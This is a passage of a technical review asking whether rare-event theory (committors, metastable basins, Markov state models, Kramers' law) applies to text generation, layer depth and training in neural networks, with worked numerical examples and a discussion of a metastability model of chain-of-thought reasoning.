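# Do neural networks meet the assumptions of rare-event theory? Long-lived states, memory and time scales in generation, depth and training

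## Rare events, committors and the three processes in a neural network

Rare-event theory is mathematics, shared by chemistry, statistical physics and probability, for systems that spend nearly all their time in a few long-lived states and pass between them seldom and quickly. Examples of these events include a protein folding and a drug molecule leaving its binding site. Direct simulation rarely captures them because it moves the atoms forward in steps of about a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second), while the events can take milliseconds, seconds or even hours (Zhu, Trizio and colleagues, *Enhanced Sampling in the Age of Machine Learning*, 2025). The theory replaces the full motion of thousands of atoms with a single number for each arrangement of them, called the committor, which is the probability that the system, left to run from that arrangement, reaches one long-lived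 state before another.

A neural network changes state step by step, as a molecule does, and some of its changes of behaviour look like rare events. For example, a language model can start repeating one sentence, continue for a hundred words or more, and then stop. Whether rare-event theory applies to such changes depends on a few conditions, which are easiest to see in a much simpler system.

### A particle in two wells

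*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) simulates a particle moving along a line under thermal noise, for comparison with a language model. The particle's potential energy is U(x) = (x² − 1)²/4, which has minima at x = −1 and x = +1 and a barrier of height 1/4 between them. When the noise is weak, the particle stays near one minimum for a long time, then crosses the barrier and stays near the other.

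The *state* of a process is whatever one must record about it at a given moment, which here is one number, the position x. A process has the *Markov property* when its present state alone determines the probabilities of what comes next. Farid's particle has this property because friction is so strong that any speed dies away at once. If the particle had some inertia, its position would no longer be enough, because a particle that reached the top of the hill from the left would probably carry on to the right. Adding velocity to the state restores the property. Much of the argument about neural networks likewise depends on what the state must include for the process to have the Markov property.

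Each valley is a *basin*, a set of states that the process tends to stay in or return to before it leaves for another set. The time it spends there before leaving is the *residence time*. A basin is *metastable* if the particle eventually leaves, but only after a residence time far longer than it takes for all trace of how it entered to fade. In Farid's landscape, a small displacement near a valley floor shrinks to about a third of its size in half a unit of time, which is the relaxation time. At a noise intensity of 0.06, the standard escape-rate formula (discussed in the next section) gives an average wait of nearly 300 units before the particle reaches the other floor, or between five and six hundred relaxation times. This is *time-scale separation*, in which motion within basins is much faster than movement between them.

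Li, Lin and Ren (2019), in *Computing Committor Functions for the Study of Rare Events Using Deep Learning*, attribute the long waits to the gap between the system's thermal energy and the height of the barrier. When the barrier is much higher than the thermal energy, the system stays put for exponentially long times and then jumps. Simulating such jumps takes a great deal of computation. Even in a simple two-dimensional double well used as a benchmark, Mouaffac, Palacio-Rodriguez and Pietrucci (2023), in *Optimal reaction coordinates and kinetic rates from the projected dynamics*, measured a mean wait of 5,600 picoseconds. With their time step of 0.1 femtoseconds, one crossing took about 56 million steps on average.

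When a system moves along a line, its position shows how far a crossing has come. Realistic systems have many more coordinates. Mouaffac and her colleagues also simulated two ball-shaped carbon molecules that meet and part in a box with 2,398 water molecules, a system of more than seven thousand atoms with three coordinates each. For such a system, we want a *rare-event coordinate* (chemists say reaction coordinate), a low-dimensional function of the state that tracks progress from one basin to the other. Strand, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *From high-dimensional committers to reactive insights*, describe it as a many-to-one map, since a great many microscopic states share each value.

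The obvious coordinate is the distance between the two carbon molecules, but it leaves out the water, so two states with the same distance may have quite different likely outcomes. Even if the full system is Markov, its projection onto such a coordinate may not be, because the omitted parts carry information about the past. *Effective dynamics using conditional expectations* (2009), a mathematical study of reduced models, deals with this by assuming time-scale separation. If everything the coordinate omits settles quickly, memory effects become negligible and the coordinate on its own behaves almost like a Markov process.

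### The committor

Call the two basins A and B. The committor q(x) is the probability that the process, started from state x, reaches B before A. On the basins themselves nothing remains to be decided, so q = 0 everywhere in A and q = 1 everywhere in B. At every other state the committor obeys an averaging rule,

q(x) = Σ_y P(x,y) q(y),

where P(x,y) is the probability that the process moves from x to y in one step. In words, the committor at a state is the average of the committors of the states that may follow it, weighted by how likely each of them is.

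The rule comes from looking one step ahead, an argument that *Uniform random spanning trees* gives for random walks on any finite connected network. The process first moves to some state y. By the Markov property, its chances from there are the same as if it had started at y, so they equal q(y), and averaging over y gives the rule. Without the Markov property, the argument fails because the chances at y would depend on the route taken to it, so no single number q(y) would exist.

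A walk on five states shows the rule at work. Doyle and Snell (2000), in *Random walks and electric networks*, tell it as the story of a man who tosses a coin at every street corner and wanders until he reaches either home or a bar. Put the states in a row, A, 1, 2, 3, B, and let the walker step left or right with probability 1/2 each. The averaging rule gives three equations:

- q(1) = ½ q(2)
- q(2) = ½ q(1) + ½ q(3)
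- q(3) = ½ q(2) + ½

Substituting the outer two equations into the middle one gives q(2) = ½ q(2) + ¼, so q(2) = 1/2. The outer equations then give q(1) = 1/4 and q(3) = 3/4.

Doyle and Snell prove that this is the only solution by taking the difference of two supposed solutions. The difference is zero at both ends and obeys the averaging rule in between. An average lies between the smallest and largest of the numbers that go into it, so the difference must reach its smallest and largest values at the ends, and it is therefore zero throughout. The same reasoning works for far larger systems, provided the process can reach A or B from wherever it is.

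The even spacing of the values is an accident of the fair coin. If the walker steps towards B with probability 0.6, the reweighted equations give the middle row of this table:

| State | A | 1 | 2 | 3 | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committor, fair walk | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Committor, 60% of steps towards B | 0 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 1 |
| Mean steps until the fair walk ends | 0 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

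State 2 is still halfway along the row, but its committor is now above two-thirds. The committor is the probability of reaching the target first under the system's dynamics, and geometric distance can be a poor guide to that probability.

The committor contains none of the information in the bottom row. If the walker stood still on 99 steps out of every 100, every duration would grow a hundredfold, but the committor would not change. The committor also exists without metastable states. The original walk has none among its inner positions, since the walker leaves each of them on the next step. Long-lived basins make the committor useful for summarising a slow process, but its definition does not require them.

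### Why chemists regard it as the ideal coordinate

*Committors and Reaction Rates from Trial Functions That Violate the Boundary Conditions* (2026) describes the committor as the optimal reaction coordinate for any rare transition between two long-lived states. Mouaffac and colleagues give two reasons for this common view. The committor predicts where a configuration will end up, and a reduced model built on it preserves the speed of the process.

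The claim about prediction is nearly true by definition, but it has practical uses. States with a committor near 1/2 are the transition states, from which the system is as likely to go forward as back. One can estimate a state's committor by starting many runs from the same configuration and counting how many end on each side. When Mouaffac and colleagues started 100 runs from the top of the barrier in their double well, 51 fell into A and 49 into B. The same procedure can also show that a coordinate is bad. If a coordinate is good, all the states that share its value at the barrier top should have committors close to 1/2. If their committors vary widely, the coordinate has left out something that determines the outcome.

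For diffusive dynamics, a model that replaces the full motion with diffusion along one coordinate never underestimates the rate of crossing from A to B. The rate is exact when the coordinate is the committor or an invertible function of it. Mouaffac and colleagues use this result, which was proved earlier, to search for a better coordinate. They vary the coordinate at random and favour versions that lower the estimated rate.

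Older work required a good coordinate to change slowly enough for all other variables to adjust to it. The committor does not meet this requirement, because a successful crossing is usually quick. *Exact dynamical coarse-graining without time-scale separation* (Lu and Vanden-Eijnden, 2014) nevertheless derives exact mean travel times from coordinates closely related to the committor, without assuming time-scale separation or metastable end states. The result covers only averages, and higher moments of the travel time can be wrong. It also applies to physical systems with an equilibrium distribution, which is a strong assumption for a neural network.

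*Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics* (2016) disputes that the committor is the perfect or exact reaction coordinate. *Nonequilibrium Optimal Reaction Coordinates for Diffusion* (2023) objects that the committor describes only the passage between A and B and ignores motion inside them. Most equilibrium chemistry satisfies *detailed balance*, the condition that in the long run every step occurs as often as its reverse. The 2023 paper points out that without it one needs two committors, one for the process and one for the process run backwards in time, and that it is unclear how to merge them into a single coordinate. Strand and colleagues solved for both in a model of a genetic switch that violates detailed balance and has several million states. Text generation violates detailed balance in an extreme way, because tokens are only ever added and no step has a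 reverse. The committor is still a probability of outcomes there, but the chemists' proofs that it is the best coordinate do not automatically apply.

The committor is also hard to estimate in practice. Zhu and colleagues point out that it is close to 0 or 1 for the vast majority of configurations and changes only in the narrow region between the basins. Data that reveal its shape are therefore scarce. If the true value at some state is one in a thousand, ten thousand runs from that state will yield about ten that reach B.

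### Three processes in a language model

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and returns a probability for every token that might come next. Most current models are *transformers*, which turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and revise these vectors through a stack of layers. The *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how the layers revise the vectors. Farid separates three processes in such a model and calls them its three clocks.

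*Generation* is the process a user sees. Its state is the context, the whole text so far, and each new token is one unit of time. The model computes a score for each possible token, and the sampler converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random and adds it to the context. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the highest scores. In the limit of zero temperature, the sampler always picks the top-scoring token, so generation is no longer random. Under the averaging rule, the committor of a context is the average of the committors of its one-token extensions, weighted by the sampling probabilities. B might be a correct final answer and A a wrong one, though a length limit may cut the text off before it reaches either.

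Generation is Markovian by construction when the state is the whole context, but that state grows at every step and never recurs. A claim that a model is back in the same loop can therefore refer only to the most recent tokens, which are a projection of the state.

*Depth* is the passage of a fixed text through the layers. The state is the set of token vectors after a given layer, and time is the layer number. Each layer adds an update to the vectors,

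x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f_ℓ(x(ℓ)),

where f_ℓ combines information from different tokens and then processes each token separately. The subscript on f matters, because every layer has weights of its own and the rule of motion therefore changes at every tick. The run is also short: Farid gives a range of 6 to about 100 layers. And nothing in it is random once the input is fixed. For a complete set of vectors, the committor in depth can thus only be 0 or 1, since the remaining layers will carry it to one outcome with certainty. Values in between arise only when an observer draws the input at random from some population of texts, or sees only part of the vectors.

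*Training* produces the weights in the first place. One unit of time is one step of the optimiser, the algorithm that nudges the weights so as to reduce the model's error on examples:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η(t) P(t) ∇L(θ(t); B(t)).

Here θ stands for the weights, L for the error and ∇L for its gradient, the direction of steepest increase. The learning rate η sets the step size. B(t) is the *minibatch*, a small sample of the training data chosen at random. This choice is the only source of randomness, so the map would be deterministic if every step used all the data.

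Farid takes the weights alone as the state of training, which is enough for plain gradient descent. Adam, a widely used optimiser, builds the factor P(t) from running averages over past gradients, so two runs with identical weights but different averages will take different next steps. As with the particle with inertia, the state has to be enlarged, here to include these averages as well as the weights. Even then, the rule of motion usually changes with the step number because the learning rate follows a schedule.

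The three processes are nested. Generating each token requires a complete pass through the layers, and so does computing each gradient in training. The weights stay fixed while the model generates text, and a single training step changes them only slightly.

### What a rare-event coordinate would be for

In a neural network, a rare-event coordinate would measure how close the system is to a switch in behaviour. It would be a number computed from the activations (the vectors inside the layers) or from the weights. Someone running the model could monitor it and intervene before the switch appears in the output.

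Some findings in Farid's survey of about 200 papers suggest that such numbers may exist. In generation, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied how repetition loops show up in the activations before they become visible in the text. In training, networks sometimes *grok*: their accuracy on unseen examples jumps long after the error on the training data has levelled off. Nanda and colleagues (2023) found internal measures that improve steadily before the jump. In depth, the predictions that researchers decode from intermediate layers improve gradually towards the final one. These quantities are candidates for a committor, as distance is for the two carbon molecules, but nobody has shown that any of them equals the probability of the outcome.

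Being able to warn of a problem also doesn't mean being able to fix it. Farid built three controllers for the small language model GPT-2, based on his analysis of how it escapes from loops. They removed exact repetition, but none produced more coherent text than the best fixed temperature. He attributes this to the controllers acting on the noise, when the context is what traps the model.

It is unsettled how far rare-event theory applies to neural networks. Farid counts metastability as proved for simplified mathematical models of depth and of training, but lists it as a conjecture for generation, where it would mean that text stays coherent for long stretches before it drifts.

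The question is therefore whether generation, depth and training have the properties that rare-event theory relies on, namely the Markov property, rules that stay fixed over time, long stays in each state and quick crossings between states, and what fails where they lack them. One view is that generation does move between long-lived states, so the theory applies much as it does to molecules. A second is that the context grows with every token and keeps changing the chances of leaving a state, which breaks the assumptions even if the stays look long. A third is that the dispute over long-lived states matters less than it seems, because the probability of reaching one outcome before another is well defined and worth knowing without them.

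## What each assumption of rare-event theory secures

Different results of rare-event theory depend on different assumptions, so when a process violates one assumption, the results that don't depend on it can still hold. The table lists what follows from each assumption and how its failure would show up in data. It includes reversibility (also called detailed balance) because several popular methods for computing committors rely on it.

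| Assumption | What depends on it | Symptom of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Markov property | The committor is a function of the present state | Runs that reach the same recorded state by different routes go on to B with different frequencies |
| Unchanging rules | One committor holds at all times, and one number can describe the transition rate | The same state leads to B more often early in a run than late, or the reverse |
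| Long residence | Exits are memoryless, so residence times are geometric (exponential in continuous time) | The chance of leaving depends on how the process entered the basin, or how long ago |
| Fast crossings | The exact basin boundaries hardly matter, and a model with a few states is enough | Estimated rates change when one shifts a boundary, and many observations fall between basins |
| Reversibility | Variational formulas for committors and time scales | In the long run some steps occur more often than their reverses |

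Long-lived states make the committor much easier to use, though it exists without them. In a metastable system the committor is nearly constant within each basin, barely changes when one redraws A and B, and converts easily into a rate.

### The state and the clock

Without the Markov property, one can still count outcomes. An observer who records only the position of a particle with inertia may find that half of all visits to the barrier top end on the right. But that fraction is an average over visits, and it will change if the mix of left-moving and right-moving particles changes. A later section discusses how much of the past a compressed description must keep.

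The averaging rule has the same function q on both sides, which assumes that the chances at y are the same now as they will be one step later. If the transition probabilities P change with the step number n, the rule becomes

q_n(x) = Σ_y P_n(x,y) q_{n+1}(y),

and one has to solve it backwards from the end. *Extending Transition Path Theory* (2020) develops the theory for this case. Take the man who wanders between home (A) and the bar (B), and let him swap his fair coin at a known moment for one that sends him towards the bar 60% of the time. At the middle corner, his committor is 0.69 once he has the biased coin. It is 0.65 if he still has one fair toss to make and 0.60 if he has two. He is standing at the same corner each time, so the corner alone no longer determines the probability. Adding the clock to the state repairs the definition, but the observer then needs data for every moment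 separately.

A deadline makes the committor depend on the time left, even when the dynamics don't change over time, because a walker with three steps left has fewer ways to reach B than one with three hundred. *Extending Transition Path Theory* gives an example in which lengthening the time window changes the character of the transitions although the dynamics stay the same.

### Two basins of two states

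A four-state chain is enough to show what metastability contributes. States 1 and 2 form the left basin, and states 3 and 4 the right. From any state, the process moves to the other state in its basin with probability 0.25 and to its counterpart in the other basin with probability 0.01. Otherwise, it stays where it is.

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0 |
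| 2 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.74 |

In the long run the process spends a quarter of its time in each state. If it starts from any other distribution, the imbalance fades. The matrix has eigenvalues 1, 0.98, 0.5 and 0.48. The first belongs to the long-run distribution, which does not change, and the other three are the factors by which different patterns of imbalance are multiplied at each step. The 0.98 applies to an imbalance between the two basins, and 0.5 and 0.48 apply to imbalances within them.

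An eigenvalue λ converts into an *implied time scale*, the time in which its pattern shrinks to about 37% of its size:

t = −τ / ln λ.

Here τ is the *lag time*, the interval between the two observations from which one estimates a transition probability. With a lag of one step, the implied time scales are 49.5, 1.44 and 1.36 steps. The slowest is 34 times as long as the next, so the process mixes thoroughly within a basin long before the two basins even out. (The average stay in a basin is 100 steps. The imbalance fades about twice as fast as that because traffic in both directions reduces it.)

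Raising the crossing probability from 0.01 to 0.2 changes the eigenvalues to 1, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The slowest time scale falls to 1.96 steps and the next is 1.44, so the two are no longer well separated. If A is state 1 and B is state 4, a process in state 2 can move only to A, with probability 0.25, or to B, with the crossing probability. The committor q(2) therefore rises from 0.01/0.26 in the original chain to 0.2/0.45 in the altered one.

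| Crossing probability | q(1) | q(2) | q(3) | q(4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 1 |

In the metastable chain, the basin determines the committor to within 0.04, so one binary label can replace the four states. The label is much less informative in the altered chain, where states 1 and 2 share a basin but have committors of 0 and 0.44. The altered chain is also more sensitive to how the target is defined. Making state 3 the target instead of state 4 lowers q(2) from 0.44 to 0.31 in the altered chain, but only from 0.038 to 0.037 in the metastable chain.

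### Why long stays end without memory

Every state in this chain has the same chance of leaving its basin, so the chain doesn't show the difficulty that arises when that chance depends on the state. Suppose instead that the process can cross between basins only by moving between states 1 and 3, with probability 0.02 in each direction. A process in state 1 then has a 2% chance of leaving the left basin on its next step, while a process in state 2 must first move to state 1.

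The difference fades quickly among the runs that stay in the basin. On the fifth step, 1.04% of the remaining runs that started in state 1 leave, compared with 0.92% of those that started in state 2. By the tenth step the rate is 0.98% for both, and it stays there.

The surviving runs have by then settled into the *quasi-stationary distribution*. This is the distribution ν over the states of a basin that reproduces itself among the runs that have not yet left:

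ν(y) = P(X_n = y, given a start from ν and no exit by step n).

For the left basin, ν puts 49% of the probability on state 1 and 51% on state 2, because runs leave through the door from state 1, which slightly lowers its share. *Jump Markov models and transition state theory* (Di Gesù, Lelièvre and colleagues, 2016) uses ν to explain when random jumps between a few states can replace detailed molecular motion. For the physical dynamics studied there, the distribution of the surviving runs converges to ν from any starting point in the basin.

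When the process starts from ν, its exit time is memoryless. Let p be its chance of leaving in one step. Runs that stay still have distribution ν after that step, so their chance of leaving on the next step is also p. The probability of staying more than n steps is therefore (1 − p)^n, which makes the exit time geometric, or exponential in continuous time. By the same reasoning, the exit time is independent of where the process leaves. In the one-door chain, p is 0.0098 and the average stay is 102 steps.

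The proof assumes fixed rules because the geometric form fails if p drifts, but it does not assume that p is small. Long residence ensures that the process settles into ν before it leaves. Let r₁ be the escape rate from ν and r₂ the next decay rate inside the basin. The memory of how the process entered fades in a time of order 1/(r₂ − r₁). *Two mathematical tools to analyze metastable stochastic processes* (2012) therefore counts a basin as metastable when 1/r₁ is much larger than 1/(r₂ − r₁). In the one-door chain, these times are about 100 steps and 1.4 steps.

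The parallel replica method of simulation relies on memorylessness. Once a molecule has stayed in a basin long enough to settle, simulators start N independent copies from the settled distribution and wait for the first to leave. If that takes a time t, they advance the clock by N × t. This works because the shortest of N independent exponential waits is itself exponential, with a rate N times as high. Someone who estimates one long wait by sampling a hundred short continuations of a text also assumes that waits are exponential. If the chance of leaving rises or falls with the length of the stay, the estimate will be wrong.

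Residence times can be geometric without metastability. In the four-state chain with crossing probability 0.2, the chance of leaving a basin is the same from every state in it, so residence times are exactly geometric, but they average only five steps. *Quasi-stationary distributions of non-absorbing Markov chains* (2024) states that studying exits from a set is useful only when the metastable state corresponds to a confined region of the state space. Researchers studying a neural network therefore need to identify that region before fitting a curve to the waiting times.

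### Kramers' law

When a potential drives the motion, as in Farid's double well, one can predict the average wait from the shape of the landscape. The equation of motion is

dx = −V′(x) dt + √(2ε) dW,

where V is the potential, V′ its slope, ε the strength of the noise and W a Brownian motion, the mathematical model of random jostling. Kramers' law for the average time to travel from one valley to the other is

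E[τ] ≈ 2π / √( V″(x\*) · |V″(z\*)| ) × exp( [V(z\*) − V(x\*)] / ε ).

The left side is the mean of τ, which here is the waiting time, not a lag. On the right, x\* is the floor of the starting valley and z\* is the top of the barrier. V″ is the curvature, so a flatter floor or barrier top means a longer wait. The exponent is the barrier height divided by the noise.

Farid's potential has curvature 2 at the bottom of each well and −1 at the top of the barrier, which is 1/4 high. At noise level ε = 0.06, the exponential is about 65 and the factor multiplying it is 4.4, which gives the wait of nearly 300 units quoted in the last section. Doubling ε cuts the wait to about 36 units, and halving it raises the wait to more than 18,000.

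*Kramers' law* (Berglund, 2011) reviews the proofs, one of which establishes the exponential part of the law by treating the escape as a series of attempts. Each attempt lasts a fixed time that does not depend on the noise, and succeeds with a small probability p. After a failed attempt, the process soon returns to the bottom of the valley, and the Markov property allows a fresh start. The number of attempts is therefore roughly geometric with mean 1/p, which grows exponentially as the noise weakens. The argument fails if attempts influence later ones, or if the landscape changes between them.

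Most attempts to cross the barrier fail. In one dimension, Berglund writes the committor as a ratio of two integrals of exp(V/ε). For Farid's particle at ε = 0.06, this ratio is about 0.04 halfway between the left floor and the barrier top.

Kramers' law applies to weak noise. In one dimension, Berglund gives a relative error of order √ε, which is about a quarter at ε = 0.06, so the figure of 300 is an estimate. In several dimensions, the formula also depends on the width of the pass, because a broader pass shortens the wait. Mathematicians did not finish proving this version until 2004.

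A system can also be slow to leave a basin without a barrier of this kind. Di Gesù and colleagues describe entropic barriers, where the potential may be flat but the exits are so narrow that the process takes a long time to reach one. The quasi-stationary distribution covers these cases too, and it gives an escape rate without assuming weak noise. It is therefore more useful than Kramers' formula for a neural network with no known potential, where one can measure how often runs leave a basin but may have no barrier height to put into the formula.

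### Where reversibility enters

When the force is the slope of a potential and the noise is uniform, the process satisfies detailed balance, which is why much of the chemical literature assumes reversibility. But some of the theory holds without reversibility. Di Gesù and colleagues point out that quasi-stationary distributions can also be defined for irreversible processes, and *Generalisation of the Eyring-Kramers transition rate formula to irreversible diffusion processes* (2015) extends the escape law beyond the reversible case.

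Some methods for computing the committor do require reversibility. *Approximating committor functions* (Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre, 2026) divides the methods that train neural networks to approximate committors into two groups, one of which is variational. Variational methods look for the function, equal to 0 on A and 1 on B, with the smallest average squared slope, where each point is weighted by its equilibrium probability. That function is the committor only if the dynamics are time-reversible. For an irreversible process, the same minimisation would in general give some other function.

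The residual methods penalise a candidate function for violating the averaging rule, and one version works for any Markov process. The training states can come from almost any distribution that covers the relevant region. But the basic version needs at least two independent continuations from every starting state, because squaring a single noisy outcome biases the penalty. This is easy to meet for generated text, since one can sample repeatedly from the same context.

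Reversibility also simplifies the time scales. Chen, Sidky and Ferguson (2019), in *Nonlinear Discovery of Slow Molecular Modes using State-Free Reversible VAMPnets*, show that under detailed balance all eigenvalues are real and any trial function gives an estimate that cannot exceed the true leading eigenvalue below 1. One can therefore search for slow motions by maximizing this estimate. An irreversible chain can have complex eigenvalues, as when it usually moves from state 1 to 2 to 3 and back to 1. Its deviations from the stationary distribution then rotate through the states as they shrink.

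### Models with a few states and how to test them

Nobody has the full transition matrix of a protein, so chemists build a *Markov state model*. They group the snapshots of a simulation into clusters, count how often the system goes from cluster i to cluster j after a lag time τ, and turn the counts into a matrix of probabilities T(τ). They then treat the cluster label as if it were a Markov process.

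Fast crossings help because the system then spends almost no time where its label is ambiguous. *Projected and Hidden Markov Models for calculating kinetics and metastable states* (Noé, Wu and colleagues, 2013) proves a strong version of this for reversible systems. Suppose the system has m metastable states, spends almost no time between them, and has a gap separating its slow time scales from the faster ones. Then a model with m hidden states describes the slow dynamics, even if the observed clusters are badly chosen. The hidden states obey the Markov property, although the cluster labels usually do not.

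When crossings are slow, or when the process moves back and forth across a boundary, a simple label records many false transitions. One remedy is to mark out a small core inside each basin and change the label only when the process enters another core. Di Gesù and colleagues describe a trade-off in the size of the cores. With very small cores, the sequence of visits is naturally Markov, but the last core visited gives little information about where the system is now. Larger cores are more informative, but the sequence is only approximately Markov, and the approximation depends on metastability.

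Two checks are standard. The *Chapman–Kolmogorov test* compares predictions over several lags with direct counts. If the labels form a Markov process with fixed rules, then

T(kτ) = T(τ)^k

for every whole number k. The *plateau test* uses the same fact in another form. If the equation holds, the implied time scales do not depend on the lag, so a plot of them against τ should be flat.

The one-door chain shows how the tests fail. Suppose we record only the basin and raise the door probability from 0.02 to 0.4. Averaged over the two states of a basin, the chance of crossing in one step is 0.2. A model built from single steps predicts that the process will be in its original basin after two steps with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The true probability is 0.76, because a process that has just crossed is next to the door and often goes straight back, and the basin label does not record that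 position. With the original door probability of 0.02, the prediction is nearly exact, at 0.9802 compared with a true value of 0.9804.

The implied time scales (in steps) that the observer would calculate for the two versions are as follows.

| Lag in steps | Door probability 0.02 | Door probability 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5 | 1.96 |
| 2 | 50.0 | 3.06 |
| 5 | 50.8 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 51.2 | 4.48 |
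| True value | 51.6 | 5.09 |

The estimates in both columns approach the true value from below. Noé and colleagues report that this is general for the systems they consider. Given enough data, the estimated time scales are too short, and the error shrinks only in proportion to 1/τ. With good separation, even a lag of one step gives an estimate within about 4% of the true value. In the right-hand column, a lag twice as long as the true time scale still leaves an error of 12% and skips over the event of interest.

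A model can pass both tests without describing any long-lived states. In the first four-state chain, the basin label is exactly Markov even when the crossing probability is 0.2, so the Chapman–Kolmogorov equation holds and the time scale is 1.96 steps at every lag. The tests check only whether the labels are Markov, so evidence of metastability has to come from the gap between slow and fast time scales.

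### What practitioners say about these checks

Specialists have used these checks for more than twenty years and still disagree about how much weight they deserve. Zuckerman, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *LiveCoMS Roundtable*, collected separate statements from developers of Markov state models and deliberately offered no consensus view. Bowman uses the plateau test to choose a lag time and otherwise mostly to weed out very bad models. He considers the real test to be whether a model predicts experimental measurements. O'Connor and Huang run both checks on their models and consider the Markov assumption valid only when the lag is sufficiently longer than the time over which memory decays.

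A long implied time scale can be a sign of error. O'Connor and Huang found that when their neural-network method gives slowest time scales ten or more times longer than a conventional model's, it has frequently overfitted. Voelz describes how a single stray trajectory, such as one protein that unfolds among many that stay folded, can be mistaken for an important slow process. Both problems could easily arise in a study of language models, where one odd text among thousands might look like a long-lived state.

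Simulations of large molecules are almost always too short, so their transition counts violate detailed balance, and many researchers force the counts to satisfy it. Giangreco and Caflisch object to this because, in their experience, it usually creates shortcuts that make the process look too fast. Molecules do obey detailed balance at equilibrium, so forcing it would be even harder to justify for a process that never had it, such as text generation.

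Zuckerman makes the most fundamental criticism, which is that standard estimates of committors and mean travel times apply the one-step averaging argument to cluster labels, which never satisfy the Markov property exactly. The resulting bias does not go away with more data. A longer lag reduces it, but lags can reach about 100 nanoseconds, long enough to skip the steps that explain the mechanism. He recommends adding a second matrix, built from trajectories that restart in A whenever they reach B. Together, the two matrices give estimates that are exact in the limit of infinite data, for any lag or choice of clusters.

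Dinner and Weare identify another source of error. During a lag, the time between two observations, a trajectory may enter B and leave again, and an ordinary transition matrix misses the arrival. They stop each trajectory when it first enters A or B, so the true committor satisfies the averaging rule at every lag. They report committors within 10% of reference values.

Rosta and Fadhluddin show that speeding up a system's slowest relaxation need not speed up the transition of interest, although these are the two quantities most often confused in this field. They took a model landscape with nine wells and searched for the change to its energies that would speed up relaxation the most. The best change they found made overall relaxation 1,308 times faster, but slowed the transition they had chosen to study to 0.76 times its original speed. When they optimised for that transition directly, it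 became 947 times faster.

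## The view that generation moves between long-lived states

*Metastable Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest theory of long-lived states in generation. It concerns *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. Some steps in this reasoning are easy, such as an algebraic manipulation, and others are hard, such as applying a relevant theorem. In this theory, easy steps move the text around within a cluster of assertions that mean roughly the same thing, and a hard step moves it to another cluster. The model seldom produces a hard step, so it stays in each cluster for a long time. For example, a model working on a mathematics problem can rearrange the same equation for many lines before it tries a new idea.

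If this view is right, most of the theory in the last section applies. The cluster would nearly determine the committor, and one escape rate per cluster would describe the waiting times.

### Clusters of easy steps

A state in this model is one logical assertion, such as a sentence or a formula, and a reasoning step is a link from one assertion to another. The assertions form K clusters with up to M members each. Links within a cluster are easy, while links between clusters are hard and have a probability proportional to a small number ε. If ε were zero, the process could never leave the cluster it started in.

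Kim and colleagues then assume that:

- within a cluster the process mixes quickly and spends a share of its time of order 1/M at each assertion;
- every cluster has at least one hard link leading out, but only a limited number of its assertions have one;
- the number of hard steps that a typical problem requires grows in proportion to K;
- reaching any other cluster, directly or through others, is about as easy as crossing a single hard link.

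They also assume the Markov property and rules that never change. To connect this with a real model, they suppose that its context window holds only the previous assertion. They do not assume reversibility, which they consider unrealistic for language. Long residence follows from the fast mixing and small ε they built into the graph, so it is not a finding about text.

### From assertions to clusters

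To describe the slow motion, Kim and colleagues collapse each cluster into a single state. The resulting chain moves from cluster C_k to cluster C_ℓ with probability

q(C_ℓ | C_k) = Σ_x μ_k(x)² · P_x(reach C_ℓ before returning to x).

The sum runs over the assertions x in C_k, and μ_k(x) is the share of time that the process would spend at x if the cluster had no exits. The last factor closely resembles the committor, with a return to x in place of basin A. Multiplying it by μ_k(x) gives a rate per step, because the process returns to x about once every 1/μ_k(x) steps. The second factor of μ_k(x) is the weight for averaging over the cluster.

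The one-door chain from the last section has two clusters of two states, with μ = 1/2 for each state and a door probability of 0.02. The chance of reaching the other cluster before returning is 0.02 from the state beside the door and 0.0185 from the other state in the same cluster. The formula gives an escape rate of (0.02 + 0.0185)/4 = 0.0096 per step, close to the true rate of 0.0098.

The slow chain has the correct escape probabilities but does not preserve the direction of moves between clusters. It counts arrivals at C_ℓ by any route, so q is positive for every pair of clusters, whether or not a hard link joins them. For example, if the hard links form a one-way ring, a process that leaves one cluster must pass through all the others before it returns, but the slow chain contains moves in both directions around the ring. Kim and colleagues state that the slow chain does not copy the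 actual moves between clusters, which in general do not form a Markov chain.

### The time to reach a target

The main theorem concerns the average time to get from a problem statement to a given conclusion. Up to logarithmic factors, it is

E[time] ≈ KM/ε.

The process spends about 1/M of its time at assertions with an exit, and on each step there it leaves the cluster with probability about ε. It therefore stays in a cluster for about M/ε steps. For the one-door chain, this estimate is 2/0.02 = 100 steps, and the true average stay is 102. The process has to make about K crossings to reach the target, so halving ε doubles the time to the target.

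The theorem requires ε to be no larger than about 1/(M (log M)⁴), so the process must stay in each cluster for a very long time. With the unspecified constants set to 1, a cluster of only ten assertions would hold the process for about 2,800 steps. Real reasoning texts are often much shorter. One 7-billion-parameter model, discussed below, averaged 120 to 160 steps per text on a set of graduate-level science questions. This comparison does not refute the model, because the constants are free and the condition may be stricter than necessary. But the theorem cannot be applied to texts of ordinary length without first measuring ε and M, and Kim and colleagues do not estimate either for a language model.

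Their theorem is also about time, which the committor does not measure. In the basic model, every step the process can take counts as valid, there is no wrong answer it could reach first, and it is certain to reach the conclusion given enough time.

### Search, reinforcement learning and distillation

The formula suggests making hard steps more likely. Raising the probability of every unlikely step would not work, because many unlikely steps stay within a cluster. Kim and colleagues therefore use *search* to find the hard links. They start several runs from a random assertion, continue them long enough to map its cluster, and then record the link by which each run leaves. After about K log K rounds, they have found every hard link with probability approaching 1 as K grows. Up to logarithmic factors, the search takes as long as solving a single problem without it.

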